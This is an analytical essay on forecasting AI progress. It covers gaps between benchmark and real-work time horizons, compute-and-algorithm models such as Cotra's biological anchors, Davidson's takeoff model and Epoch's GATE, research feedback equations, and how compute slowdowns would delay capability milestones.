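Another objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault that lies elsewhere. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of them, and an 80% horizon read directly from the success rates would be close to zero however good the agent was.

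If a fifth of the tasks in both of OpenAI's groups were impossible throughout the year, dividing every success rate by 0.8 and repeating the conversion would give October horizons of 4.1 hours at 50% and 44 minutes at 80%. The gap at 50% would fall from 18 to about 10, so impossible tasks on this scale would explain some of the gap but far from all of it.

Impossible tasks would affect the growth rate more. Without a correction for them, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled in 5 months and its 80% horizon in about 19 months. With the correction, they doubled in 3.9 and 6 months. METR's doubling time is 3.6 months on its newest tasks and 4.3 months for models since 2023 on the previous suite. A modest share of impossible tasks could account for nearly all of the apparent slowdown at 50% and much of it at 80%. The real share is unknown, and people fail at real projects too, so a fair test would need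 human success rates on the same tasks.

A third possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies in Naam's comparison. Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by three points on Epoch's software index, which is less than one doubling of the horizon. But Fable 5.2 has a larger lead on Epoch's own work, which gives this possibility some support, since benchmarks may understate how useful Anthropic's models are.

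Anthropic's figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR's assessment of the company doesn't help much, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence to keep it from competitors. Even if Anthropic is well ahead, that would not explain the gap at OpenAI and Google, because Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's models only with that company's own models.

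### A delay or a slower trend

A constant gap delays every milestone by the same amount. If horizons on real work are always 18 times shorter than on METR's tasks, they are 4.2 doublings behind, or 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the gap widens, the real-work horizon has a longer doubling time, so later milestones are delayed more than early ones.

The table shows how long it would take from October 2026 to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours). It uses the OpenAI horizons without correcting for impossible tasks.

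| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks at 50%: 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 50%: 2.2 hours, constant gap | 3.6 months | 22 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 50%: 2.2 hours, recent pace | 5 months | 31 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 80%: 16 minutes, constant gap | 3.6 months | 33 |
| OpenAI's tasks at 80%: 16 minutes, recent pace | about 19 months | over 170 |

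In the second row, real work stays 15 months behind the benchmark at every later milestone. In the third row, the lag grows from 24 months at a horizon of one working month to about 34 months at a horizon of ten working years.

In the last row, a reliable month of unassisted research work would arrive in the 2040s, the kind of forecast Naam's argument supports. That date depends on a growth rate estimated from two months of data on tasks much shorter than any in the two groups used here, and it is sensitive to the share of impossible tasks. The 50% figures are better evidence, and they support a delay of one to two years in reaching a working month. They don't show whether performance on real work is also improving more slowly, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the same seven months.

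## Models built from compute, investment and algorithmic progress

A structured model calculates when spending, chips and research will raise effective compute to the level required for a given milestone. The equations are short, and most disagreement is about the numbers in them, especially how fast new ideas get harder to find, and about whether algorithms improved on their own or only because compute grew.

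### From spending to effective compute

Let M be the money a company spends on its largest training run and H the number of operations each dollar buys. Training compute is then

C = M × H.

If S is the efficiency of the company's algorithms relative to a base year, effective compute is

E = C × S = M × H × S.

The inputs multiply, so their yearly growth factors do too. Suppose that companies use four times as much training compute each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and a system that needs 1,000 times today's level is ln 1,000 / ln 12 = 2.8 years away. If training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the system is 4.6 years away.

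Compute has lately grown a little faster than fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate and calculates that the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's if that growth lasted until 2030. For algorithms, that report cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, the 1,000-fold target is 3 years away at the low algorithmic rate and 2 years away at the high one. For a target this close, the uncertainty about algorithms therefore shifts the date by only a year.

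### How research improves algorithms

The equation for S comes from economics, where growth theorists use it to relate research effort to productivity. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, applies it to both chips and algorithms:

(dS/dt) / S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β).

The left side is the growth rate of S. R is the amount of research done per year, and θ is a constant chosen so that the equation matches the initial growth rate. The exponent λ determines how much the growth rate rises with more research. With λ = 0.4, doubling R raises the growth rate by only 32%, since many researchers work on the same ideas. The exponent β (which Epoch writes as φ) determines how much harder progress gets once people have found the easy improvements. With β = 0.32, each doubling of S lowers the growth rate by 20% if R stays the same.

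To find the steady pace, write g_S for the growth rate of S and g_R for that of R. Taking logarithms of the equation gives

ln g_S = ln θ + λ ln R − β ln S,

and differentiating with respect to time gives

(dg_S/dt) / g_S = λ g_R − β g_S.

When g_S is steady, the left side is zero, so

g_S = (λ/β) × g_R.

If g_S starts above this value, the right side of the previous equation is negative and g_S falls towards the value, and if it starts below, it rises towards it. Algorithms therefore improve at a constant exponential rate only while research input also grows exponentially. If research input stays constant, progress becomes slower and slower.

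Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses a version of this rule in which each doubling of cumulative research spending produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Davidson expected that spending to grow 25% a year once investors recognised AI's potential. Software efficiency would then grow 1.25 × 25 = 31% a year, doubling about every 2.2 years.

### When research feedback accelerates progress

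Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the same chips do twice as much AI research work, so assume R = kS for some constant k. Substituting this into the research equation gives

(dS/dt) / S = θ × k^λ × S^(λ − β).

If λ exceeds β, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next come sooner. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, algorithms keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. An AI that improves itself therefore accelerates progress only if the extra research it does more than offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

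Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. This ratio corresponds to r in the superexponential curves of the *AI 2027* forecast, for which the forecasters chose a value of 0.9 by judgement. For research labour, Epoch's figures are λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which give r = 0.946, a gentle acceleration. If the first doubling took six months, S would become infinite after a little over nine years.

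Nobody expects algorithms to become infinitely efficient, so Epoch adds a ceiling on efficiency. The growth rate shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so halfway there, growth is half what it would be without the ceiling. Epoch considers ceilings anywhere from 50 to 100 million times the efficiency of 2025, and calls the choice highly speculative.

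The exponents are not much better supported. Epoch took λ = 0.4 from Stockfish, a chess program, because Stockfish had by far the best data. It took the ratio λ/β = 1.25 from several kinds of software, including chess and computer vision, and divided λ by this ratio to get β. Whether feedback accelerates depends on the small difference between λ and β, and neither value comes from research on frontier language models.

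### How far compute can replace labour

The assumption that R rises in proportion to S is also generous. Researchers test ideas by training models, and more researchers don't create more chips to train them on. A common way to combine research labour L with experiment compute K, both measured relative to today, is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ sets how well a surplus of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At ρ = 1 the two inputs are interchangeable. As ρ falls, the scarcer input matters more, and at ρ = 0 the formula becomes √(L × K). The table shows how much research gets done when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't.

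| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 times the research | 51 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| −0.5 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| −2 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

The formula is symmetric in compute and staff, so the table also applies when compute grows and staff stays the same. At ρ = −0.5, a company with ten times the chips and the same staff does 2.3 times as much research.

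The sign of ρ can matter more for research feedback than whether λ exceeds β. If ρ is negative, research (R) on a fixed stock of chips approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers a company runs. The growth rate of S must then fall, because R stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find. If ρ is 0, R rises only with the square root of S, so acceleration requires ½λ to exceed β. Epoch's values for research labour do not meet this condition (0.2 against 0.32). If ρ is positive, R eventually rises in proportion to S, which the simple comparison of λ with β assumes.

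Davidson's best guess is −0.5, and Epoch's default in GATE is −0.65. Both numbers describe how tasks combine in the economy as a whole. Davidson calls the evidence only weakly relevant, and Epoch took its value from economists' estimates. An AI company may not resemble a whole economy. For example, researchers short of chips might learn to get more from small experiments, which would act like an increase in K.

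### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra forecast when a company could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she first estimated how much compute training such a model would take with 2020 algorithms, then projected when that much compute would become affordable.

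Cotra based the threshold on the human brain because it is the only known example of general intelligence. "Training" a brain could mean one childhood or the whole of evolution, so Cotra divided 90% of the weight among six answers, called anchors, and gave the other 10% to the possibility that all of them are much too low.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
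| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network as powerful as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
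| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The "horizon" here is the amount of experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt, measured by how long a person would take to absorb as much data. It is unrelated to METR's time horizon. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that has to run a company to find out whether its plan was good needs far more compute for each lesson. Cotra considered the length of this horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

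The evolution estimate assumes that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, with nervous systems like a nematode worm's on average. Cotra raised the lifetime estimate from 10^27, partly because human-made things are rarely as efficient as their natural counterparts.

To estimate how much effective compute would be affordable, Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. The forecast, which has a median of about 2050, does not include AI speeding up this growth by contributing to research.

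### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson kept Cotra's threshold and added the feedback. Davidson's best guess in the Full Takeoff Model is that AI trained with 10^36 operations, using 2020 algorithms, could perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. But Davidson assumed that AI would take over tasks gradually before then, and that 10^32 operations would be enough for 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. This gap of four orders of magnitude is also a guess, and Davidson thought anything from one to eight was plausible. Extrapolating from the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests about five, while comparing intelligence with brain size in humans and other animals suggests about two.

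At each small time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, uses that to determine how many tasks AI can do, and then calculates how much research and production people and AIs do together. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate equations of the same form for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their results set the capital, compute and automation for the next step.

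Partial automation helps in two ways. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work done on each. AI can then also do far more of its own half than people ever did, though the human half holds the total back. If AI takes over a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between

1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

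At Davidson's ρ of −0.5, the second exponent is 3. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. Davidson also assumes that machines do some tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. In software research, the compute used to run experiments does these tasks.

The pace of investment in the simulation also changes once AI can do about 6% of tasks, when investors "wake up". From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles about every three years.

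With Davidson's best guesses, AI takes about 12 years to go from handling 20% of tasks to handling 100% if only human investment drives progress, and about 5 years if AI also contributes. AI's contribution shortens the transition this much despite fairly strong bottlenecks because companies keep buying chips throughout, unlike in a scenario where AI improves itself on fixed compute. When Davidson drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, the median was about 3 years, and 80% of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

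### GATE

Cotra projected spending and Davidson set rules for it, but in Epoch AI's GATE model a single planner chooses it. Each year, the planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and all other capital. The aim is to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, with consumption in later years counting for less. If AI is likely to be able to do much of the world's work, the best plan is to consume less now and build chips.

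The planner can't buy all the chips at once. The faster the world expands its stock of chips, the more each additional one costs, because factories and their specialised equipment take years to build. About 30% of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

GATE's threshold for automating all tasks, 10^36.5 operations, is Epoch's rough central estimate from Cotra's report. Epoch assumes that AI can do about 10% of tasks at the start. The fraction f stays there until effective compute reaches a lower threshold E₀ and then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

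f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log E − log E₀) / (log T − log E₀),

where T is the threshold for full automation. Epoch's default settings put E₀ at roughly 10^30.5, so each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of tasks. Reaching 10^33.5, for example, would bring the total to 55%.

Here E includes the computation a model uses on each task as well as its training compute. Letting a model work longer on a problem can make up for less training, and by default Epoch counts 100 times more computation per task as equal to 10 times more training. This works only up to a limit, beyond which the planner has to train a bigger model.

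In Epoch's model, AI contributes to research indirectly. AI raises output, and the planner spends some of the extra output on chips and research, which makes AI better. Epoch measures research input in dollars, without saying whether people or AIs do the work. This lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14, because Epoch estimates that doubling research spending raises the labour input by much less than double, while β stays at 0.32. Software research funded in proportion to S would then slow down rather than accelerate, and continued fast growth has to come from more chips and a growing budget.

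Epoch lists several things it left out of the model. The planner stands in for companies that in reality compete with each other. The model also leaves out training data, which could run short, so its predicted date for automation could be too early. In the model, AI does not speed up research outside computing, which probably makes the predicted economic effects too small.

### The threshold is a guess

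Critics of all three models can point to the anchors' medians, which span 13 orders of magnitude. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux", with many inputs not pinned down. The later models don't provide a check on them, because Davidson and Epoch both based their thresholds on Cotra's.

One reply is that the anchors can still put bounds on the date. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a defence of the method on the blog Cold Takes, called the method the best available at the time and argued that even some of the more extreme milestones in Cotra's report would probably come within reach this century. That is useful for answering someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away, but much less useful for choosing between 2028 and 2035.

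Errors in the guess also matter less when growth is fast. When effective compute grows 12-fold a year, being wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by 11 months. At 4.5-fold it moves the date by 18 months, and at the 2.5-fold pace in Cotra's projections by about two and a half years. Growing through all 13 orders of magnitude would take 12, 20 or 33 years at these rates. The reply is weakest for high thresholds, because reaching them would require very fast growth to last for a decade or more.

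### The inputs are forecasts too

Davidson had measurements suggesting that algorithms double in efficiency every one to two years, but assumed two and a half years as a cautious estimate for the kind of training that human-level AI would need. Assuming faster progress would have brought the forecast forward by two to five years.

The supply of chips limits how long training compute can keep growing at its current rate. Epoch's dashboard shows the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training runs grows 5-fold. If both trends continued, the share of new chips needed for the largest run would double every year. If that share started at 5%, it would reach 100% in a little over four years.

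Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes the same limit for companies as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the industry because most of the world's AI compute belongs to others or serves other purposes. Within a few years they may hold a much larger share, and their growth would then depend on how fast the world makes chips. Epoch thinks speeding up chip production enough to compensate would take dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

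Sarma and colleagues still consider these inputs among the better evidence forecasters have. Compute follows from the economics of hardware, and investors who commit large sums have reason to inform themselves. But Sarma and colleagues also want independent researchers to challenge the models' core assumptions and compare the models' predictions with what happens, as people do with climate and economic models.

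GATE avoids extrapolating investment by assuming that a planner with excellent foresight chooses it. Epoch offers optional settings for a planner who is unsure how much compute automation needs, or who undervalues research because much of the benefit goes to others. These settings make the investment path more realistic, but they require guessing more parameter values.

### Compute and algorithms rose together

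The most damaging objection is that the historical record contains little direct evidence of how much algorithmic progress has contributed to AI capability. Each generation of frontier models has used both more compute and better algorithms than the last, and almost nobody has trained a huge model with the methods of 2012.

Researchers have tried several ways around this. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to the published results of 231 language models, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did something similar for image recognition. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained old designs themselves. In a separate study, Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability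 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares estimates from all four studies. The table converts these estimates to yearly factors and uses the revised total from the retraining study.

| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Published language model results, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Price of running models at a fixed test score | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
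| Retraining old designs, all gains at the scale of notable models | 2.1 times | – |
| Retraining old designs, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | – |

The figure for prices measures something slightly different. By training a small model to imitate a large one, a company can make existing AI abilities cheaper without necessarily extending them.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They removed modern refinements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Together, all the tested changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the transformer. Multiplying the separate reductions would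 have given 21.7. Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about 22,000 for the whole period, most of which the tested changes do not explain.

The researchers found most of the gain by training both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy level of accuracy to 29 at a harder one. The researchers extrapolated this to about 10^22 operations, the 2023 level on the trend for notable models, which is lower than the trend for the best ones. At that scale, the switch to early transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more for larger models, contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain of 3,360, and everything else contributed the remaining factor of 2.6.

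On this account, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from a few old ideas that yield larger gains as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2, showing no progress, when measured against ordinary transformers.

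This difference affects the forecast when compute growth changes. In the worked example, compute grew fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold a year. Suppose that the whole threefold gain had come from scale, so that S = C^a. Then a = ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79. If compute growth fell to 1.5 times a year, the efficiency gain would fall to 1.5^0.79, or 1.4 times. Effective compute would grow only 2.1-fold a year, and reaching the 1,000-fold target would take 9.5 years, compared with 4.6 if efficiency still grew threefold a year. Both assumptions fit the same history, and both give 2.8 years if compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

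The retraining study doesn't prove the extreme case. Its largest networks had only 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so its figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation and would change if the LSTM's trend were slightly different. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs' results. The study's total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues', and the gap could come from better training data or from many small improvements that the study didn't test. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that the larger estimate is about ten times too high because the statistical method used to produce it counts some of the effect of compute as algorithmic progress.

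The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times more compute in initial training would have, but nobody has established how much that gain depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to observe algorithmic progress directly by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. Its estimates varied widely, and it had too few models of very different sizes to test whether progress depends on scale.

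### What the estimates imply for feedback

The same uncertainty affects the condition for accelerating feedback. In the steady state, λ/β equals the growth rate of S divided by that of R, so a forecaster can estimate the ratio from past data, but the estimate depends on what counts as research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites staff growth of about 140% a year at AI companies since ChatGPT, compared with about 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector. The table uses both rates, as well as a mixture that weights company staff and compute equally, with compute growing fivefold a year.

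| Research input | λ/β if algorithms improved 2.7-fold a year | λ/β if only the scale-independent 1.1-fold counts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff across the sector | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Staff of AI companies | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Company staff and compute, equally weighted | 0.8 | 0.07 |

These figures are rough because the efficiency estimates cover 2012 to 2023, while the growth of company staff is more recent. In the first two rows, feedback on fixed chips accelerates if the ratio is above 1. In the bottom row, the ratio has to be above 2 because AI can multiply the labour but not the chips. Results in the left column alone range from strong acceleration to none. In the right column, feedback never accelerates, and without new chips, each improvement by AI researchers would soon take much longer than the last.

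## What the forecast says if compute slows or a company pauses

Extending METR's trend line gives the same dates whether AI companies keep multiplying their compute or stop buying chips. Estimating the effect of a slowdown requires a rule that connects compute to capability, and the estimate depends heavily on what slows down. In one published model, AI reliably completes month-long tasks seven years later if compute follows OpenAI's spending projections from 2025. Another model estimates that Anthropic's recent six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

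### The Lucas critique

Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. After the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and the large forecasting models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

The economist Robert Lucas attacked this reasoning in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976. The pattern had arisen while firms and workers did not expect inflation to stay high. Once a government made high inflation permanent, they would expect it and build it into prices and wages, and the gain in employment would disappear. Lucas argued more generally that people's decisions depend on what they expect, so a new policy changes the relationships that forecasters measured under the old one.

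Lucas accepted that the models' short-term forecasts were accurate. They stayed accurate even as the true relationships drifted because forecasters regularly refitted their equations, shifted the constants to absorb recent errors and made little use of data from before 1947. But a model with a small error next quarter can still have an enormous one in ten years, or under a policy nobody has tried. AI forecasters also refit their models. In April 2026, two AI Futures Project forecasters cut their central estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

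Lucas's critique also applies to structured models. The models he criticized had separate equations for consumption, investment and wages. A structured model of AI progress can predict the effect of a compute slowdown only if its constants stay the same during the slowdown. Scaling laws would probably hold, since they describe how networks learn. The rate at which researchers find better algorithms might change, because researchers short of chips would work on different problems.

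### Horizon growth in proportion to compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link METR's horizon to compute with two equations. The first makes the horizon h depend on effective compute, which is training compute C times algorithmic efficiency S:

h = F(C × S).

They assume nothing about F except that it is smooth. The second is the usual equation for algorithmic progress, with experiment compute K as the only research input:

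(dS/dt) / S = θ × K^λ × S^(−β).

Writing g for a growth rate, the derivation has four steps.

1. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then g_h = ε × (g_C + g_S).
2. In the steady state of the second equation, g_S = (λ/β) × g_K.
3. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research and development (R&D) compute, both grow at the same rate g as the total. So g_h = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.
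4. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. With λ/β also constant, ε must have been constant too.

A constant ε means that F is a power law, h = a × (C × S)^ε for some constant a. If it stays one, horizon growth remains proportional to compute growth:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year while the horizon doubled every 7 months. If the growth rate of compute halved, to twofold a year, compute would take two years to grow as much as it previously did in one, and the horizon would double every 14 months.

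Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the second equation. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when compute and horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Frontier companies rarely release such a series of models, so the researchers used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does.

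The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. That share rose to 95% after a correction for Llama's training, which used the same amount of text for every model size and so left the largest models short of data.

The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms don't change. Doubling the horizon this way takes 4.6 times the training compute.

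The researchers don't consider the experiment decisive, since it covers only two families and the line flattens a little at the top. It also tests only the first equation. The algorithms stayed fixed within both families, so the results provide no evidence on whether algorithmic progress slows when experiment compute does.

The slowdown would be much smaller without that second link. The same data imply that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. If they kept improving at that rate regardless of compute, a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would reduce horizon growth by only 26%, and the doubling time would rise from 7 months to 9.5 rather than 14.

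Gundlach and colleagues found in a retraining study that most measured algorithmic gains came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, which provides some indirect support for the link. If efficiency follows S = C^a, then g_h = ε × (1 + a) × g, which has the same form as the result in step 3. Horizon growth would then be proportional to compute growth even if experiments contributed nothing to it.

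### OpenAI's projection and the delays

To estimate OpenAI's past compute, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed its R&D spending from 2018 to 2025 using the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, leaving out the cost of serving customers. To convert dollars into operations, they made some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. On a logarithmic scale, the line for compute has nearly the same slope as the line for the time horizons of OpenAI's models.

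The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's internal spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that operations per dollar keep improving at the past rate and that compute keeps growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Version of the model | Delay compared with the old trend |
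|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% | Constant ε | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% | Constant ε | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% | Constant ε | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% | ε falls as compute grows | 7 years |

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after 2028. Milestones at higher reliability are also delayed more, because the 80% horizon is shorter and has further to grow when the slowdown starts.

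The table also gives an estimate of how severe the slowdown is. A month of work is about two doublings longer than a week, and those two doublings add two years to the delay. An 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by another 2 to 2.6 doublings, which add three more years. Each doubling after 2028 must therefore take 12 to 18 months longer than before, or about 19 to 25 months in total if it previously took 7. Since the horizon and compute have grown at similar rates, this corresponds to compute growing by a factor of only about 1.5 a year.

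The bottom row comes from a robustness check that replaces the straight line with a curve that flattens as compute grows. The curve fits the Llama and Qwen results slightly better, explaining 97% of the variation, and lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues therefore regard their main delays as a lower bound if returns to compute are diminishing. But the change also shows how sensitive the forecast is to a slight bend in data from small open models.

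### Algorithms may have momentum

The derivation assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately when compute growth changes. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by noting that compute is growing so fast that half of any adjustment happens within months, though they add that it would take somewhat longer in a slowdown.

How much longer depends on λ. Suppose compute growth falls from 3.3-fold a year to 1.5-fold. Under the second equation, the pace of algorithmic progress takes about nine months to fall halfway to its new level if λ = 1, and about 22 months if λ = 0.4, the value Epoch AI took from a chess program. With λ = 0.4, a slowdown beginning in 2028 would have much of its effect on algorithms in 2030 or later, and milestones in the first few years would slip less than the table suggests.

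A company could also change how it divides its compute between training and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues show that this would hardly affect their result if the company already divides compute in proportion to what each contributes. A company that had been giving too much compute to one could reduce the slowdown by moving some to the other.

### The horizon sped up and training compute did not

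The derivation assumes that the time horizon doubled steadily every seven months, but for models released since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to three or four months. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute growth must also have sped up.

Training compute has not sped up by nearly enough to explain why the doubling time fell from seven months to four. That would have required compute to grow 11 to 17 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that frontier training compute grew four to five times a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard put it at five times in November 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's share of operational AI compute rose during 2025, to 10 to 15% by the end of the year, so OpenAI's total compute grew faster than the world's. That doesn't establish how fast its R&D compute grew, so growth in compute for experiments could make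 up some of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) should allow a sharper test than one company's tax filings, because it launched estimates of compute use at five leading developers.

The most likely explanation is that something besides the amount of compute improved. Reasoning models may be responsible, because reinforcement learning may have made each operation more useful. AI may also have helped with research, which the model leaves out by assuming that experiment compute is the only research input. Under that assumption, extra labour from people or AI has no effect on progress, so AI can't speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and expect their model to hold only until AI starts speeding up its own development.

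In its November report on Anthropic, METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. If that boost continued during a compute slowdown, it would nearly cancel a halving of compute growth, leaving progress at 85% of its old pace. That is probably too optimistic, because AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments they design. A 1.7-fold boost at a company whose compute is growing also doesn't show that progress would accelerate if compute stopped growing. The boost is good evidence that forecasts should include AI labour, but weaker evidence that AI can keep speeding up its own development without limit.

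The faster trend also changes which milestones a slowdown would affect. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 50% horizon on METR's tasks would reach a working month around May 2027, and the 80% horizon in early 2028. OpenAI's projected slowdown starts at about that time, so it would do little to delay either milestone but would delay horizons of a working year or more. Horizons on real work are shorter. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the 50% horizon would not reach a month until about August 2028 even at the fast pace, so a slowdown in 2028 could still delay it considerably.

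### What OpenAI planned to spend in 2026

OpenAI has revised its plans since the projection. A source said in February that the company was aiming for roughly $600 billion in total compute spending, with annual revenue expected to reach $280 billion by 2030 (Reuters, *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier touted a figure of $1.4 trillion (torre.news, *OpenAI resets spending expectations, tells investors compute target is around $600 billion*, 2026). The Information's 2025 article had a headline figure of $350 billion. These totals may cover different years and kinds of spending, so the plan hasn't necessarily grown since 2025.

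A spending total is still enough for a rough estimate of growth. If OpenAI raises its spending on compute by the same factor every year, reaching a five-year total of $600 billion requires spending to double each year from $20 billion in 2026, or to grow by a factor of 1.35 each year from $60 billion. If the price of compute also halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, OpenAI's compute would grow by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.6 a year.

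That is well below the fivefold growth of frontier training compute, but above the 1.5-fold growth implied by the later years of the 2025 projection. On these figures, the slowdown would be milder but start earlier. But the total includes compute used to serve customers, so R&D compute could grow faster or slower depending on how OpenAI divides its chips.

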